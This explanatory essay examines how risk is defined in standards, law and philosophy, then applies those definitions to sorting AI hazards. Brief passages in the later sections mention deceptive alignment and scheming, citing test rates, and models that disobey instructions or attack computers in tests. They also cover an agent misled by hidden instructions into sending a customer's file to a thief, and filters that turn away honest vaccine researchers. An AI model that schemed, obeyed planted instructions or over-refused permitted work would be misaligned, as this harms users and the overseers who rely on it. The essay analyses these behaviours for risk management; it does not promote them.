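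Regulators face the same problem when a harm is extreme but very unlikely. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* points out that multiplying probability by severity can make such a harm look minor. It argues that the Act implicitly puts severity first and considers probability afterwards. So a definition that counts only harm still leaves open how to combine the harm's probability and severity.

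### Better or worse than what?

It might seem easy to exclude gains from the formula by replacing "≠" with "<", so that a state is a risk only if it would make someone worse off:

**W(with S) < W(without S).**

But this doesn't work, because whenever S is an uncertain gain, the absence of S is an uncertain loss. If rain would make the farmer better off than no rain, then a dry day would make her worse off than a wet one, and it is just as uncertain. So if she has a chance of rain, she also has a risk of a dry day.

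This sounds natural in the farmer's case, but it would be odd to say that someone with a lottery ticket runs a risk of not winning the jackpot. The difference seems to be the *baseline*, the situation we compare the outcome with. The farmer counts on some rain in a normal year, whereas no sensible person counts on winning a lottery.

Whether an outcome counts as a loss depends on the baseline it is compared with. Suppose a worker has a 90% chance of a €1,000 bonus. If she doesn't get it, she is no poorer than she was last month, but she is €1,000 worse off than if she had got it. Compared with the average result of €900, missing the bonus is a shortfall of €900 and receiving it is a gain of €100. The question doesn't arise under Guide 51 in this case, because missing a bonus is neither an injury nor damage.

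A definition that excludes gains therefore needs a baseline that stays the same whichever state we ask about. This could be the person's present condition or what she is entitled to. Her present condition is often a good choice, but it works badly if she is already ill. If a treatment slows her disease without stopping it, she will be worse off next year than she is today, although the treatment has only helped her.

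### Whose loss is it?

We also have to say whose welfare W measures. If a thief may take €100 from a woman, and €100 is worth the same to each of them, the theft won't change their total welfare. If W measured the total, the theft wouldn't be a risk. But it is a risk for the woman, so we need to apply the formula to one person at a time.

ISO 31000 defines risk in terms of objectives rather than welfare, and the two can conflict. If smokers give up cigarettes, a tobacco company may miss its sales targets while its former customers live longer. Their quitting is an uncertain event with a bad effect on the company's objectives.

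Holton denies that a company can bear risk. On his account, only self-aware beings can be exposed and uncertain, and organizations aren't self-aware. They are conduits through which owners, employees and other people take risks. One objection is that companies own property, buy insurance and go bankrupt, and people often speak of the risks companies face. Holton can treat this as shorthand for what may happen to the people involved.

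The shorthand can leave out a large part of the loss. Suppose a company with €1 million in assets owns a dam whose failure would cause €10 million in damage to the houses below. If the dam fails, the company can pay out only €1 million before it goes bankrupt, and its shareholders lose that money. The homeowners bear the other €9 million. A manager who records only what the company could lose will record only a tenth of the damage.

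If risk depends on welfare, Holton seems to be right, unless a company has a welfare beyond that of its people. Speaking of a company's risks is harmless when its owners bear the whole loss, but if others bear some of it, we need to name them.

### Which definition suits AI?

The AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in 2023, describes risk as a measure that combines an event's probability with the size of its consequences. Following ISO 31000, it allows the consequences of AI systems to be positive, negative or both. ISO 31000 focuses on organizations, but the framework also considers harm to individuals, communities, society and the environment. A definition of risk can therefore include gains without being limited to what an organization might gain or lose.

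The EU AI Act defines risk only in terms of harm. The European Commission's slides *Risk management logic of the AI Act and related standards* (2024) explain that this definition matches other EU product laws and Guide 51, and contrast it with definitions based on the "effect of uncertainty". The Act is one of 26 laws, including those on machinery, toys and medical devices, that share key terms and procedures. A company that puts AI into a machine can therefore use one definition of risk for both the machine and the software. The slides also criticize two international standards on managing AI, ISO/IEC 23894 and ISO/IEC 42001, for defining risk differently and focusing more on organizations than on products.

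The two texts also have different purposes. NIST wrote for organizations deciding whether and how to use AI, which need to consider what they might gain. The EU's legislators wanted to protect people from AI systems that others build and sell, including people who never agreed to accept the risk.

The EU still considers benefits. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* argues that lawmakers do this in a separate step, when they weigh possible harm against a system's purpose. For example, the Act bans systems that infer people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. An excepted system may intrude on workers just as much, but its purpose can justify the intrusion.

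*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* uses Guide 51's definition of risk rather than ISO 31000's, for two reasons. Many experts reject the idea that risk includes gains, and ISO 31000 is mainly about risks to an organization, whereas advanced AI could harm society as a whole. The second reason is much stronger, because a developer that considers only its own objectives could overlook harm to outsiders, while disagreement among experts doesn't show which side is right. The developer can make protecting outsiders one of its objectives, but their protection would then depend on the developer's choice.

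Europe's standards bodies also count only harm. CEN and CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), a draft standard numbered prEN 18228, gives risk two components, the probability of harm and its severity. According to its introduction, the draft is based on established principles of product safety and is meant to support the AI Act. It is "not intended for managing risk faced by organizations". Damage to property or the environment is relevant only when it can affect people's health, safety or fundamental rights. A company's losses from a chatbot's poor sales are therefore outside the draft's scope.

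On 7 May 2026 the draft went to enquiry, when national standards bodies and others can comment. iTeh Standards' *AI Risk Management* lists 30 March 2027 as the publication date. In Finland, SFS (2026) set a comment deadline of 9 July. DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026), the German and English version, came out on 11 September with a comment deadline of 11 November.

To speed up the standards for the Act, CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided to skip the formal vote on a draft if its enquiry has a positive result. They then leave comments from the enquiry for the next version. If the risk standard takes this route, critics of its definition are unlikely to change the first edition.

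The standard takes full legal effect only after it has been published and the Commission has cited it in the EU's Official Journal. Companies that follow it are then presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) reports that the first standard to reach this point under the Act was EN 18286, on quality management.

### A diagnostic tool under both definitions

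In an invented example, a hospital examines 10,000 people a year for skin cancer, and 100 of them have it. The hospital's doctors find 60 of these cases. An AI tool that looks for skin cancer in photographs would find 75 if it replaced the doctors, but it would miss some of the 60 they find. In this example, finding the cancer early saves the lives of 40% of the people who have it.

| People with the cancer | Number | Effect of replacing the doctors |
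|---|---|---|
| Only the tool finds it | 20 | 8 lives saved |
| Only the doctors find it | 5 | 2 lives lost |
| Both find it | 55 | None |
| Both miss it | 20 | None |

If the hospital took saving lives as its objective under ISO 31000, it would record the eight expected lives saved as an opportunity and the two expected deaths as a threat. The tool would then save six more lives a year than the doctors. On a strict reading, though, only deviations from what is expected count as risk. If the hospital already expects these results, the risk is that the true numbers will be better or worse.

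Under Guide 51 and Article 3(2), the risk is that the tool will harm a patient by missing a cancer that the doctors would have found. For a patient chosen at random, the probability of dying this way is 2 in 10,000, and the severity is death. The eight lives saved don't reduce this figure, but they matter later, when someone decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The European draft requires providers to set criteria for that decision but doesn't specify an acceptable level.

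The size of the harm depends on the baseline. The tool misses 25 cancers, and finding them all early would have saved ten people. The harm is therefore ten deaths compared with a perfect diagnosis, but two compared with the doctors. The second comparison is better for deciding whether to replace the doctors, since a perfect diagnosis isn't available. The first shows how much room there is for improvement.

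If nobody can tell in advance which patients the tool will fail, every patient has reason to prefer it, because it is four times as likely to save her life as to cause her death. A hospital that rejected the tool by considering only the two deaths would lose six more patients a year than it would with the tool.

But suppose the developer trained the tool on very few pictures of dark skin. All five people whom only the doctors would diagnose are among the hospital's 1,000 dark-skinned patients, and all twenty whom only the tool would diagnose are among the other 9,000. A dark-skinned patient then has a 2 in 1,000 chance of dying because of the tool and no chance of being saved by it. The hospital would still save six more lives overall than before, so a manager who looked only at the total wouldn't notice this harm. A manager who listed the harm separately and asked who would suffer it could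 keep the doctors for dark-skinned patients and use the tool for everyone else. The hospital would then save all eight lives without losing the two.

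## Can something be a risk for reasons other than its probability?

In 2017 the American climber Alex Honnold climbed the face of El Capitan in California without a rope. He was the best in the world at this kind of climbing and had trained for years, so he probably wasn't going to fall. Yet most people would say that he took an enormous risk. In The Philosophers' Magazine, the philosopher Duncan Pritchard argues that probability only partly explains why. He thinks the climb was also risky because Honnold could so easily have died, just by putting one foot slightly wrong.

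Pritchard's *modal account* of risk, from 2015, makes this idea more exact. Philosophers call a complete way that things could have been a *possible world*, and a world is close to ours if little would have to change for it to be actual. On the modal account, an unwanted event is a high risk if it happens in some close world, however improbable it is. The risk is higher when the nearest such world is closer. With a rope, Honnold would have died only if he had slipped and the rope had also failed, so the nearest world in which he died would have been further away.

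But "unlikely" covers a wide range. Suppose Honnold had a 1% chance of dying. That is 10,000 micromorts, more than many middle-aged men face in a year, and he would have faced that risk in under four hours. So people who measure risk by probability can also call the climb very risky. To show that closeness matters apart from probability, Pritchard needs two events that are equally probable but not equally close.

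### Two bombs with the same probability

Pritchard imagines that a scientist has hidden a bomb in a town. In one version, it explodes only if six particular numbers between 1 and 49 come up in the next national lottery, which has a probability of about 1 in 14 million. In the other, it explodes only if three things all happen: the weakest horse in the Grand National wins by at least ten furlongs (two kilometres), the worst football team left in the FA Cup beats the best by at least ten goals, and the Queen decides to say a whole sentence in Polish in her next public speech. Pritchard stipulates that this combination also has a probability of 1 in 14 million.

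He thinks the lottery bomb is clearly much riskier. It would explode if a few coloured balls fell differently, whereas a great deal would have to change for the other bomb to explode.

Ebert, Smith and Durbach (2020), in *Varieties of Risk*, put the two cases to 105 people in Britain. Far more of them preferred to face the bomb with the strange trigger than preferred the lottery bomb. But most said the risk of an explosion was equal, and only about a third said it was higher for the lottery bomb. The survey gave the same odds for both bombs, which may have encouraged people to answer "equal", but the results don't suggest that Pritchard's judgement is obvious.

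People may also have preferred the strange trigger because they didn't believe the odds. A bookmaker quoted Ebert and colleagues 5,000 to 1 for a football result like the one in the example. If the three events were independent and each had a probability of about 1 in 5,000, the bomb would have a 1 in 125 billion chance of exploding, about 9,000 times smaller than the lottery bomb's. Anyone who suspected this had a reason based on probability to prefer the strange trigger.

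### Harms that happen in every nearby world

Holton concluded that the man who jumps from an aeroplane without a parachute faces no risk, because his death is certain. On the modal account, his risk is as high as it could be, because he dies in our own world and no other world is closer to ours. The account gives the same result for any harm that actually happens, even a freak accident.

Grossi (2025), in *Are all truths maximally risky?*, accepts that settled harms are cases of maximum risk, whereas Hansson has argued that there is a risk only while the outcome is unsettled. Grossi builds on Williamson's *Probability and Danger* (2009), in which safety depends on what happens in close possible worlds. If a man gets shot, he wasn't safe from being shot, and if being at risk is the opposite of being safe, he was at risk.

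Grossi's argument works only if everyone is either safe or at risk. Holton could say that the man without a parachute is neither, because he is doomed. So the argument doesn't refute the view that inevitable harms aren't risks, but it does show that anyone who holds this view needs a third category.

Low risks pose a harder problem for the modal account. Ebert and colleagues imagine someone about to drill into a wall in a 1970s house in Western Australia. If the wall contains asbestos, the modal risk that it does is at its maximum, so a low modal risk would guarantee that there is no asbestos.

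Pritchard replies that we have to distinguish the actual risk from what someone can reasonably judge it to be on limited information. But suppose the owner knows only that 1% of such walls contain asbestos. She may want to say the risk is low but she will wear a mask in case she is unlucky. On the modal account, calling the risk low commits her to saying there is no asbestos, and if she could be confident of that, she wouldn't need the mask.

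Grossi answers with a more extreme case. John has lived for over a month above buried nuclear waste that kills anyone who stays that long. It seems wrong to say that John's risk of dying from radiation is low just because he doesn't know the waste is there. That is a good reason to look beyond John's own evidence. But people who relate risk to evidence can say that his risk is low given what he knows and very high given what we know, and they can still describe the homeowner's 1% risk as low.

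### Risks that add up

Suppose two friends bet on a fair 20-sided die. Anna loses €5 if it lands on 2, and Ben loses €5 if it lands on anything above 1. Ben obviously runs the greater risk. But the modal account makes their risks equal, as Hirvelä points out with a similar bet in *Metaphysics of risk and luck*. On that account, only the closeness of the nearest world in which the harm happens matters, and a world in which the die lands on 2 is just as close as one in which it lands on 3 or 20. Ben's eighteen extra ways of losing therefore make no difference.

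Hirvelä's solution is to count all the worlds in which the harm happens and give the closer ones more weight. He scores each world for its similarity to ours, divides each score by the total so that the scores add up to 1, and adds the scores of the worlds where the harm happens.

Suppose the die actually lands on 1, and there is just one world for each result. Our world gets a similarity of 1, and we might give each of the 19 others 0.9. The total is 1 + 19 × 0.9 = 18.1. Anna's risk is 0.9/18.1, or about 5%, and Ben's is 17.1/18.1, or about 94%.

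These figures are close to the ordinary probabilities of 5% and 95%. They also follow the same rules: no score is negative, all the scores add up to 1, and if two events can't both happen, the score for one or the other happening is the sum of their scores. Hirvelä has in effect kept the mathematics of probability and given extra weight to worlds like ours. But nobody has a good way to choose the weights. Nothing about the die makes 0.9 a better figure than 0.99, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says more generally that it is far from clear how to define the distance between worlds.

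On Hirvelä's account, an unwanted state that holds in every possible world has a risk of 1, the highest possible. He welcomes this result, so his account doesn't exclude harms that are certain to happen either.

### Events that need explaining

Ebert and colleagues replace closeness with normality. If a car won't start and its owner says "that's not normal", she means that something must explain it, such as a dead battery. An event can be very improbable without being abnormal in this sense. A lottery draw has to produce some set of six numbers, and 14, 6, 32, 20, 12 and 41 would need no more explanation than any other set. If the Queen said a sentence in Polish, however, that would need a lot of explanation.

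On their *normic account*, a risk is high if the harm would need little explanation, given the evidence. This makes the lottery bomb riskier than the bomb with the strange trigger, as Pritchard thought. But abnormal things do happen, so a wall can contain asbestos even if the risk was low. This avoids the modal account's problem with the drill.

The normic account also supports what Ebert and colleagues call *checklist reasoning*. Someone worried about being late for a meeting might reason that her car is unlikely to break down and the roads are unlikely to be jammed, so her risk of being late is low. If "low" means a probability below 5%, this reasoning can fail, since two independent causes at 4% each give her a 7.84% chance of being late. On the normic account it can't fail, because being late for one reason or the other needs as much explanation as the more normal of the two.

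Courts reason in a similar way. To convict someone of theft, a prosecutor in many countries must prove that the defendant took the property, meant to keep it, and didn't have the owner's permission. Courts apply the standard of proof to each element separately. If the three elements were independent and each was 95% probable, the probability that all three were true would be only about 86%.

Ebert and colleagues accept that such practices may need reform. A long list of low risks can add up to a high one. If a machine can fail in 100 independent ways, each with a probability of 1%, it has about a 63% chance of failing. An engineer who rated each of the 100 a low risk and so declared the machine safe would be making a serious mistake.

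They describe another difficulty themselves. Suppose the scientist's lottery draws six numbers from 99 instead of 49. The probability of an explosion falls to about 1 in 1.1 billion, 80 times lower. But the winning numbers would still need no special explanation, so the normic risk stays the same. The modal risk doesn't change either, since the balls could still easily fall that way.

Because of cases like these, they suggest keeping both the probabilistic and the normic notions of risk, as two ways of making the everyday idea precise. The one-third of their respondents who thought the lottery bomb riskier may then have been using the normic notion correctly, rather than misjudging the probability. In a talk also titled *Varieties of Risk*, Ebert (2026) again presented all three notions and rejected the modal one. Grossi also favours several notions, but would keep the modal one.

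The existence of several notions of risk explains why people disagree, but not what they should do when the notions conflict. Ebert and colleagues leave that question for later work. Hirvelä objects that without a rule for choosing between the notions, nobody can say what this view predicts in a particular case.

### Three questions, and a broader idea of uncertainty

Engineers have mostly kept probability in their definitions of risk but stopped treating it as the whole of risk. *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) defines risk as a "set of triplets". Each triplet consists of the answers to three questions: what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. For the house by the river, the answers might look like this.

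| What can happen | Probability in a year | Cost | Probability of at least this cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow water covers the ground floor | 0.8% | €30,000 | 1% |
| Deep water fills the ground floor | 0.19% | €100,000 | 0.2% |
| The flood destroys the house | 0.01% | €700,000 | 0.01% |

The expected loss is €240 + €190 + €70 = €500 a year, the same as for a 1% chance of a €50,000 bill. But the table also shows that the family could lose €700,000, which they need to know to decide how much insurance to buy.

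Kaplan and Garrick extend their definition to cover uncertainty and completeness, since a list of scenarios is misleading if it leaves out an important one. The designers of Castle Bravo would have needed to include a scenario involving lithium-7. The question "What can happen?" already excludes impossible harms, but the triplet doesn't prevent someone from listing a harm with a probability of 1. Still, *On the Quantitative Definition of Risk* describes risk as depending on "what you do and what you know and what you do not know", which suggests that Kaplan and Garrick had uncertain harms in mind.

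Terje Aven defines risk as the uncertainty and severity of an activity's consequences, without reference to probability. Probability is only one way to describe that uncertainty, and it can hide how much the person who assigned it knew.

Suppose engineers put the yearly chance of collapse at 1 in 1,000 for each of two bridges. The figure for one comes from records of thousands of similar bridges. The other bridge has a new design, and its figure is little more than a guess. The probabilities are the same, but Aven would describe the risks differently, because new evidence could easily change the figure for the new bridge. The town that owns it has more reason to pay for tests before opening it.

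Aven's definition keeps all three conditions if we apply them to consequences. If people know exactly what consequences an activity will have, there is no uncertainty and so no risk, whether the harm is certain or impossible.

### What probability does better

Supporters of the probability view can accept that people also care about closeness, explanations and the quality of the evidence, but they argue that none of these shows how much harm to expect. If 14 million towns each had their own lottery bomb and their own draw, an average of one town would explode in each round. Switching every lottery from 49 numbers to 99 would reduce that to about one town every 80 rounds. A government should pay a great deal for that switch, even though the change would reduce neither the modal nor the normic risk.

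This seems to me decisive for choices where we know the probabilities. When we don't, thinking about closeness can help. An engineer who has no idea how often a valve fails can still see that, with a second valve, two things have to go wrong before there is an accident. But the second valve is worth having because it makes an accident less probable, and it hardly does that if one fire would disable both valves.

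### Which conditions survive?

All of these accounts exclude impossible harms. The modal account depends on the nearest possible world where the harm occurs, and the normic account on the most normal one, but an impossible harm occurs in no possible world. *An ontological analysis of risk in Basic Formal Ontology* defines risk without using probability, and it also calls possibility "a central tenet of all discourses about risk". In its example, Paul walks under an unstable ceiling. He doesn't want the ceiling to fall on him, and that is enough to make its possible fall a risk, whether or not he knows about it.

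The accounts still disagree about what has to be possible. On the modal account, Hansson's grass snake poses no risk of poisoning in any world where its biology is the same, but it can pose that risk on an account that makes risk depend on evidence.

These accounts also keep the requirement that someone's welfare or wishes be at stake, since a harm has to be unwanted, or its consequences have to matter to people. They drop the requirement of uncertainty, because Honnold's climb has the same modal risk whatever anybody knows, and Paul's ceiling is a risk even if an engineer is sure it will fall.

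The modal and normic accounts also count certain harms as risks. On the normic account, a harm that happens in every world compatible with the evidence has the maximum risk. Excluding certain harms therefore can't be justified by what all theories of risk have in common. The better argument for excluding them is that people have to deal with a certain loss differently from a possible one, as with the bridge builder's late steel.

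## How do the three conditions sort the hazards of AI?

Lists of the dangers of AI often mix different kinds of things. "Biased training data" is a fact about a system, while "loss of control" is an event that may happen. "Discrimination" could be a harm that people already suffer or one they may suffer later. A company needs to know which, because it can compensate people for a harm that has happened but can only take precautions against one that may happen.

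### From hazard to harm

Safety engineers think of an accident as a chain that begins with a hazard, a source of possible harm. A *hazardous situation* is one in which people, property or the environment are exposed to the hazard. A *hazardous event* may then cause the harm.

*AI Hazard Management* (Schnitzer, Hapfelmeier and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from self-driving cars. It cites evidence that standard object-detection software recognizes light-skinned pedestrians significantly better than dark-skinned ones, and names biased training data as a possible cause. The full chain might look like this.

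| Link in the chain | Example |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The car's software learned from too few pictures of dark-skinned people |
| Hazardous situation | A dark-skinned woman crosses the road in front of the car |
| Hazardous event | The software doesn't recognize her, and the car doesn't brake |
| Harm | The car injures her |

An engineer who counts a self-driving car's training pictures may find that only 2% show dark-skinned people. The hazard is then certain, but nobody knows whether the car will hit anyone. Suppose it has to brake for 1,000 dark-skinned pedestrians a year, fails to recognize one in 10,000, and injures half of those it misses. The expected number of injuries is 1,000 × 0.0001 × 0.5 = 0.05 a year, so the probability of an injury in a given year is about 5%. If the car stays in a garage, its training data are just as biased, but the probability is zero.

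*AI-Related Risk* (Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati, 2024) applies an analysis from research on natural disasters, and that analysis explains this result. It divides a risk into hazard, exposure and *vulnerability*, which is how easily the exposed people or things come to harm. If any of these is missing, there is no risk. The car in the garage is a hazard, but it poses no risk because nobody is exposed to it.

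Schnitzer and colleagues define an AI hazard more narrowly, as an underlying cause of a system's failure to do what its makers intended. This definition fits the car, but a system can also cause harm while working as intended, as when a chatbot built to answer chemistry questions gives a poisoner a correct answer. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* therefore argues that safety must also cover harm that arises from the intention itself.

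### The OECD's incidents and hazards

The OECD, an intergovernmental organization of mostly rich countries, has proposed separate terms for harm that has happened and harm that may happen. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) defines an *AI incident* as an event, circumstance or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. The harms covered are injury to people's health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of human rights and certain other legal rights, and damage to the environment, communities or property. An *AI hazard* is a similar event or circumstance that "could plausibly lead to" an incident.

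The words "could plausibly lead to" apply the condition that a risk is not impossible, so something that can't lead to harm isn't an AI hazard. They also exclude harms that are barely possible, such as the dropped pencil that destroys the world, but not harms that are certain. Something sure to lead to an injury could plausibly lead to one, so on a literal reading it is a hazard until the injury happens.

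The OECD's term "hazard" is also broader than the engineers' term, because it includes near misses. Suppose a hidden instruction gets an AI agent to try to email a customer's file to a thief, but the email fails because the mail server is down. Perset and Aranda would call this a hazard. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) would call it an incident, and notes that no consensus on the definition had emerged by July 2025.

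The choice affects which events companies have to report. Either way, the risk comes from the next attempt, which may succeed, since the failed one can't hurt anyone now.

An incident can also happen before anyone uses a system. Perset and Aranda point out that a developer may infringe copyright by training a model on protected material. So some of the dangers on a list may already have happened, even if the developer hasn't released the model yet.

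### Sorting in steps

The three conditions and the distinction between hazards and harm suggest a simple procedure:

1. Name the state, with a period and a place if possible.
2. Say whose welfare it would change.
3. Ask whether it has happened, is sure to happen, may happen or can't happen.
4. Send a harm that has happened to incident handling, one that is sure to happen to whoever can provide a remedy, and one that may happen to risk assessment. If it can't happen, record that it was excluded and why.

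"Bias" is too vague to name a state, because it could refer to the training data, the system's output or the people it disadvantages. "The tool will reject qualified women next year because they are women" is specific enough for someone to judge whether it is certain.

Asking whose welfare would change rules out technical faults that hurt nobody. The OECD's definition differs in counting a violation of someone's rights as harm. If a company secretly reads a man's medical file and never uses it, he may be no worse off in any way he could notice. Someone who wants to include this case has to treat having one's rights respected as part of welfare.

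Sometimes nobody knows whether a harm has already happened. For example, a thief may have got customers' data from an AI agent last month without the company noticing. Under the formula, a past theft isn't a risk, but the company should still check the agent's records and treat the theft as a possible incident until it has done so.

If no change of plan can prevent a harm that is sure to happen, the remedy may have to be compensation.

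An exclusion is justified only if the reasons for it are sound. A company might exclude theft by email because its chatbot has no internet connection. If it adds a connection a year later, somebody needs to notice that the reason no longer applies. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, recommend that an organization's list of risks also include the assumptions behind it, the methods used to find the risks, and later changes. This information would also help anyone reviewing the exclusions.

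### Five cases

In each of these cases, suppose that the facts in the second column are known.

| Case | What is already a fact | Harm that has happened or is sure to happen | Harm that may happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hiring tool with a measured bias | It selects women less often than equally qualified men | Women have missed interviews | A repaired version still rejects some women unfairly |
| A data centre's electricity use | It draws power day and night | Power stations emit more carbon dioxide | The local network fails on a hot evening |
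| An agent that hidden instructions can mislead | Some hidden instructions work in tests | None known | A thief gets customers' data |
| Help with making a biological weapon | The model can explain some dangerous steps | Safeguards turn away some honest researchers | An attack kills people |
| Loss of control over an advanced system | Models sometimes disobey instructions in tests | Damage from earlier incidents | A system does great harm and nobody can stop it |

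The hiring tool in an earlier example selected 30% of men and 21% of women. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women applied for interviews, and a check shows the two groups were equally qualified. At the men's rate, the tool would have selected 300 women instead of 210, so 90 women missed an interview, though the employer can still contact them.

The interviews that women have already missed because of the tool's bias are an incident. If the employer uses the same tool next year, more women will almost certainly miss interviews. That harm is too certain to count as a risk, and it calls for a remedy, such as repairing or withdrawing the tool. After a repair, nobody can be sure that the bias is completely gone, so a risk remains.

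*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* gives a similar example, in which a language model's biased output harms some groups. It rates the likelihood as "occasional", a category that covers probabilities from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10 and also harm that "will occur several times". As with the chatbot's ten million conversations, a harm that is unlikely to happen to any one applicant can be almost certain to happen to someone.

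A data centre's use of electricity isn't itself a loss of welfare, so we have to name what follows from it. Suppose the centre draws an average of 80 megawatts, or 80 × 8,760 = 700,800 megawatt-hours over a year. If the power stations emit 400 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, they emit about 280,000 tonnes a year to supply it. These emissions are certain as long as the centre runs as planned on this power, though the operator can reduce them by buying cleaner power or using less.

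A blackout on a hot evening is different, because the network may or may not cope. The operator could also leave after five years, while local households keep paying for a power line built for the centre. Someone who listed only "electricity use" as a risk would probably overlook both possibilities.

As with the "lethal trifecta", the agent's weakness is certain but a theft isn't. Even if the company can't repair the weakness, it can reduce exposure by giving the agent access to fewer files, and reduce vulnerability by changing passwords often, so that stolen ones soon stop working.

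Even if a model can certainly help someone make a biological weapon, an attack also requires a person who wants to kill people and has the materials and enough skill. Some attackers might succeed without the model, so we need to know what difference it makes.

Suppose ten people a year try to make such a weapon, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success without the model and a 3 in 10,000 chance with it. The model adds 10 × 2/10,000 = 0.002 expected attacks a year, or one every 500 years. If an attack would kill 100,000 people, that is 200 additional expected deaths a year. These figures are invented, but they show why even a very improbable harm can justify expensive precautions.

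Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, use this danger to illustrate a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe in a given context. They call the ability to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons a "hazardous event". By their own definitions, though, an event is something that can cause harm by happening, and an ability is better described as a hazard. Someone who lists the ability as the event may stop there, without asking who would use it or what else they would need. (Developers often decide when to add safeguards by setting capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability.)

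Safeguards also have drawbacks. With enough users, a filter that refuses questions about dangerous viruses is sure to refuse some vaccine researchers too, so the developer should provide a remedy, such as separate access for researchers whose identity it has checked.

**Loss of control** covers everything from an agent that ignores a stop command for an hour to a system that permanently takes power from humanity. These outcomes differ so much in probability and severity that they need separate entries.

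In some versions the hazard itself is uncertain. The other "hazardous event" in the safety case by Feakins and colleagues is *deceptive alignment*, in which a model appears to share its developers' aims while pursuing different ones. A trained model may already be deceptively aligned without anyone knowing. We can then work out the probability of harm the same way as for the undetected tumour.

Tests can provide some evidence. Feakins and colleagues cite work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models for deception. In that work, a training method reduced *scheming*, the secret pursuit of unapproved aims, from over 10% to under 1%. If a model schemed in 0.5% of its tasks after release, it would do so about 500 times in 100,000 tasks. Scheming would then be practically certain, but whether it seriously hurt anyone would depend on what the model could do and who was watching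 it.

Suppose an AI agent attacks another company's computers during a test, and its developer had foreseen this risk. The risk has now become an incident, but another attack is still a risk.

### Article 9 and harms that are certain

Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to identify and analyse known and reasonably foreseeable risks. The 2021 draft of the Act did not define "known" or "foreseeable", so the legal scholar Jonas Schuett suggested definitions in *Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act*. Under his definitions, a risk is known if the harm has already happened or is sure to happen, and foreseeable if it has not yet occurred but people can already identify it.

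On this reading, a certain harm can be a risk, which contradicts the condition that a risk is not certain. The part about past harm is easier to reconcile with the three conditions. If a chatbot gave someone dangerous medical advice last year, that injury is over, but another user may be injured in the same way. The provider knows about the danger, and the next injury is uncertain.

We could avoid the contradiction by taking "known risk" to mean a harm that people know is possible, as when a mother knows her daughter may crash the car.

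But under this reading, a provider that found its product was certain to injure people could claim that Article 9 no longer applied, because the injury was not a risk. That would be absurd in a law meant to protect people. The definition in Article 3(2), which combines probability with severity, also allows a probability of 1. So Schuett's reading suits the law better, even though it doesn't fit the three conditions.

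A provider can still use the sorting steps within the process that Article 9 requires. Schuett describes a cycle in which a provider assesses the risks, takes measures against them and assesses them again, until the remaining risk is acceptable. If the provider can't reach that point, it must stop development and deployment. A harm that is certain can go through the same cycle, as long as the provider looks for a remedy instead of estimating a probability it already knows.

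Schuett also addresses whose knowledge counts. "Known" refers to what an organization could find out with reasonable effort, so it can't escape its duties by not looking. For example, a risk should count as known if a public database of AI incidents has a relevant entry. For harms that have not happened yet, he suggests that the effort should grow with the possible damage, so a provider should find it extremely hard to argue that a catastrophe was unforeseeable. In the formula's terms, the evidence E is what a careful provider would have, which may be much more than the actual provider collected.

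### What goes wrong in identification

The steps work only on states that someone has thought of. Ziosi and colleagues reviewed the literature on *frontier AI* (highly capable general-purpose systems) and found several reasons why developers may miss some states.

They found that many developers' safety frameworks focus on what a model can do and tends to do, with less systematic attention to how people will use it and what it will have access to. The same model may be fairly harmless in a chat window but dangerous as an agent with access to a company's email and customer files. Someone who tested only the model's abilities could give it the same rating in both settings.

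Developers also often assess a model before other companies have built products with it. A developer can't easily list the harms of a medical product that nobody has designed yet. The company that designs it may understand its patients but know little about the model. Each can reasonably think the other is better placed to find the danger, and then neither looks for it.

Ziosi and colleagues warn that databases of past incidents are unrepresentative. Many depend on voluntary reports, so they may contain the events that attracted the most attention, which may not be the most frequent or serious. Suppose one system has wrongly refused benefits to 1,000 poor families, and another has insulted ten celebrities. If the database has one report about the benefits and five about the insults, anyone who ranks harms by the number of reports will put the insults first. These databases also can't contain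 kinds of harm that have never happened.

Developers can also use published lists of AI risks, though these can look complete when they aren't. Engineers have more systematic methods. In a *hazard and operability study*, for example, they go through a process part by part and use words such as "no", "more" and "less" to ask what would happen if something didn't go as planned. For the agent, someone using "more" might ask what happens if it sends a thousand emails instead of one. These methods were developed for systems with clear limits and predictable behaviour, and Ziosi and colleagues think frontier AI can strain them.

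Feakins and colleagues criticize writers on AI safety cases for concentrating on catastrophes. Under one influential proposal, harm is catastrophic only if it reaches roughly "billions of dollars in damages or thousands of deaths". But a model that flatters its users can strengthen their prejudices or harm their mental health while staying far below that threshold. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a wrongly specified goal becomes a hazardous event only when the damage would reach billions of dollars, and who should decide.

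In the chain from hazard to harm, a wrongly specified goal is a hazard however much damage it may do, and the limit applies only to the harm. A developer may reasonably write one safety case about catastrophes and another about smaller harms, which are overlooked only if nobody writes the second case.

### Harms that build up gradually

Hazards are hardest to sort when the harm has already begun but nobody knows how far it will go. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes two ways AI might cause humanity's extinction or permanent decline. In a *decisive* catastrophe, a very powerful system does the damage in one abrupt event. In an *accumulative* one, many smaller disruptions weaken society over the years, until an event it could once have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

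Her example is set in 2040. AI-generated falsehoods have destroyed much of people's trust in one another, surveillance is everywhere, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and criminals can break into household devices. Then a cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash, riots follow, and governments can't cooperate well enough to restore order.

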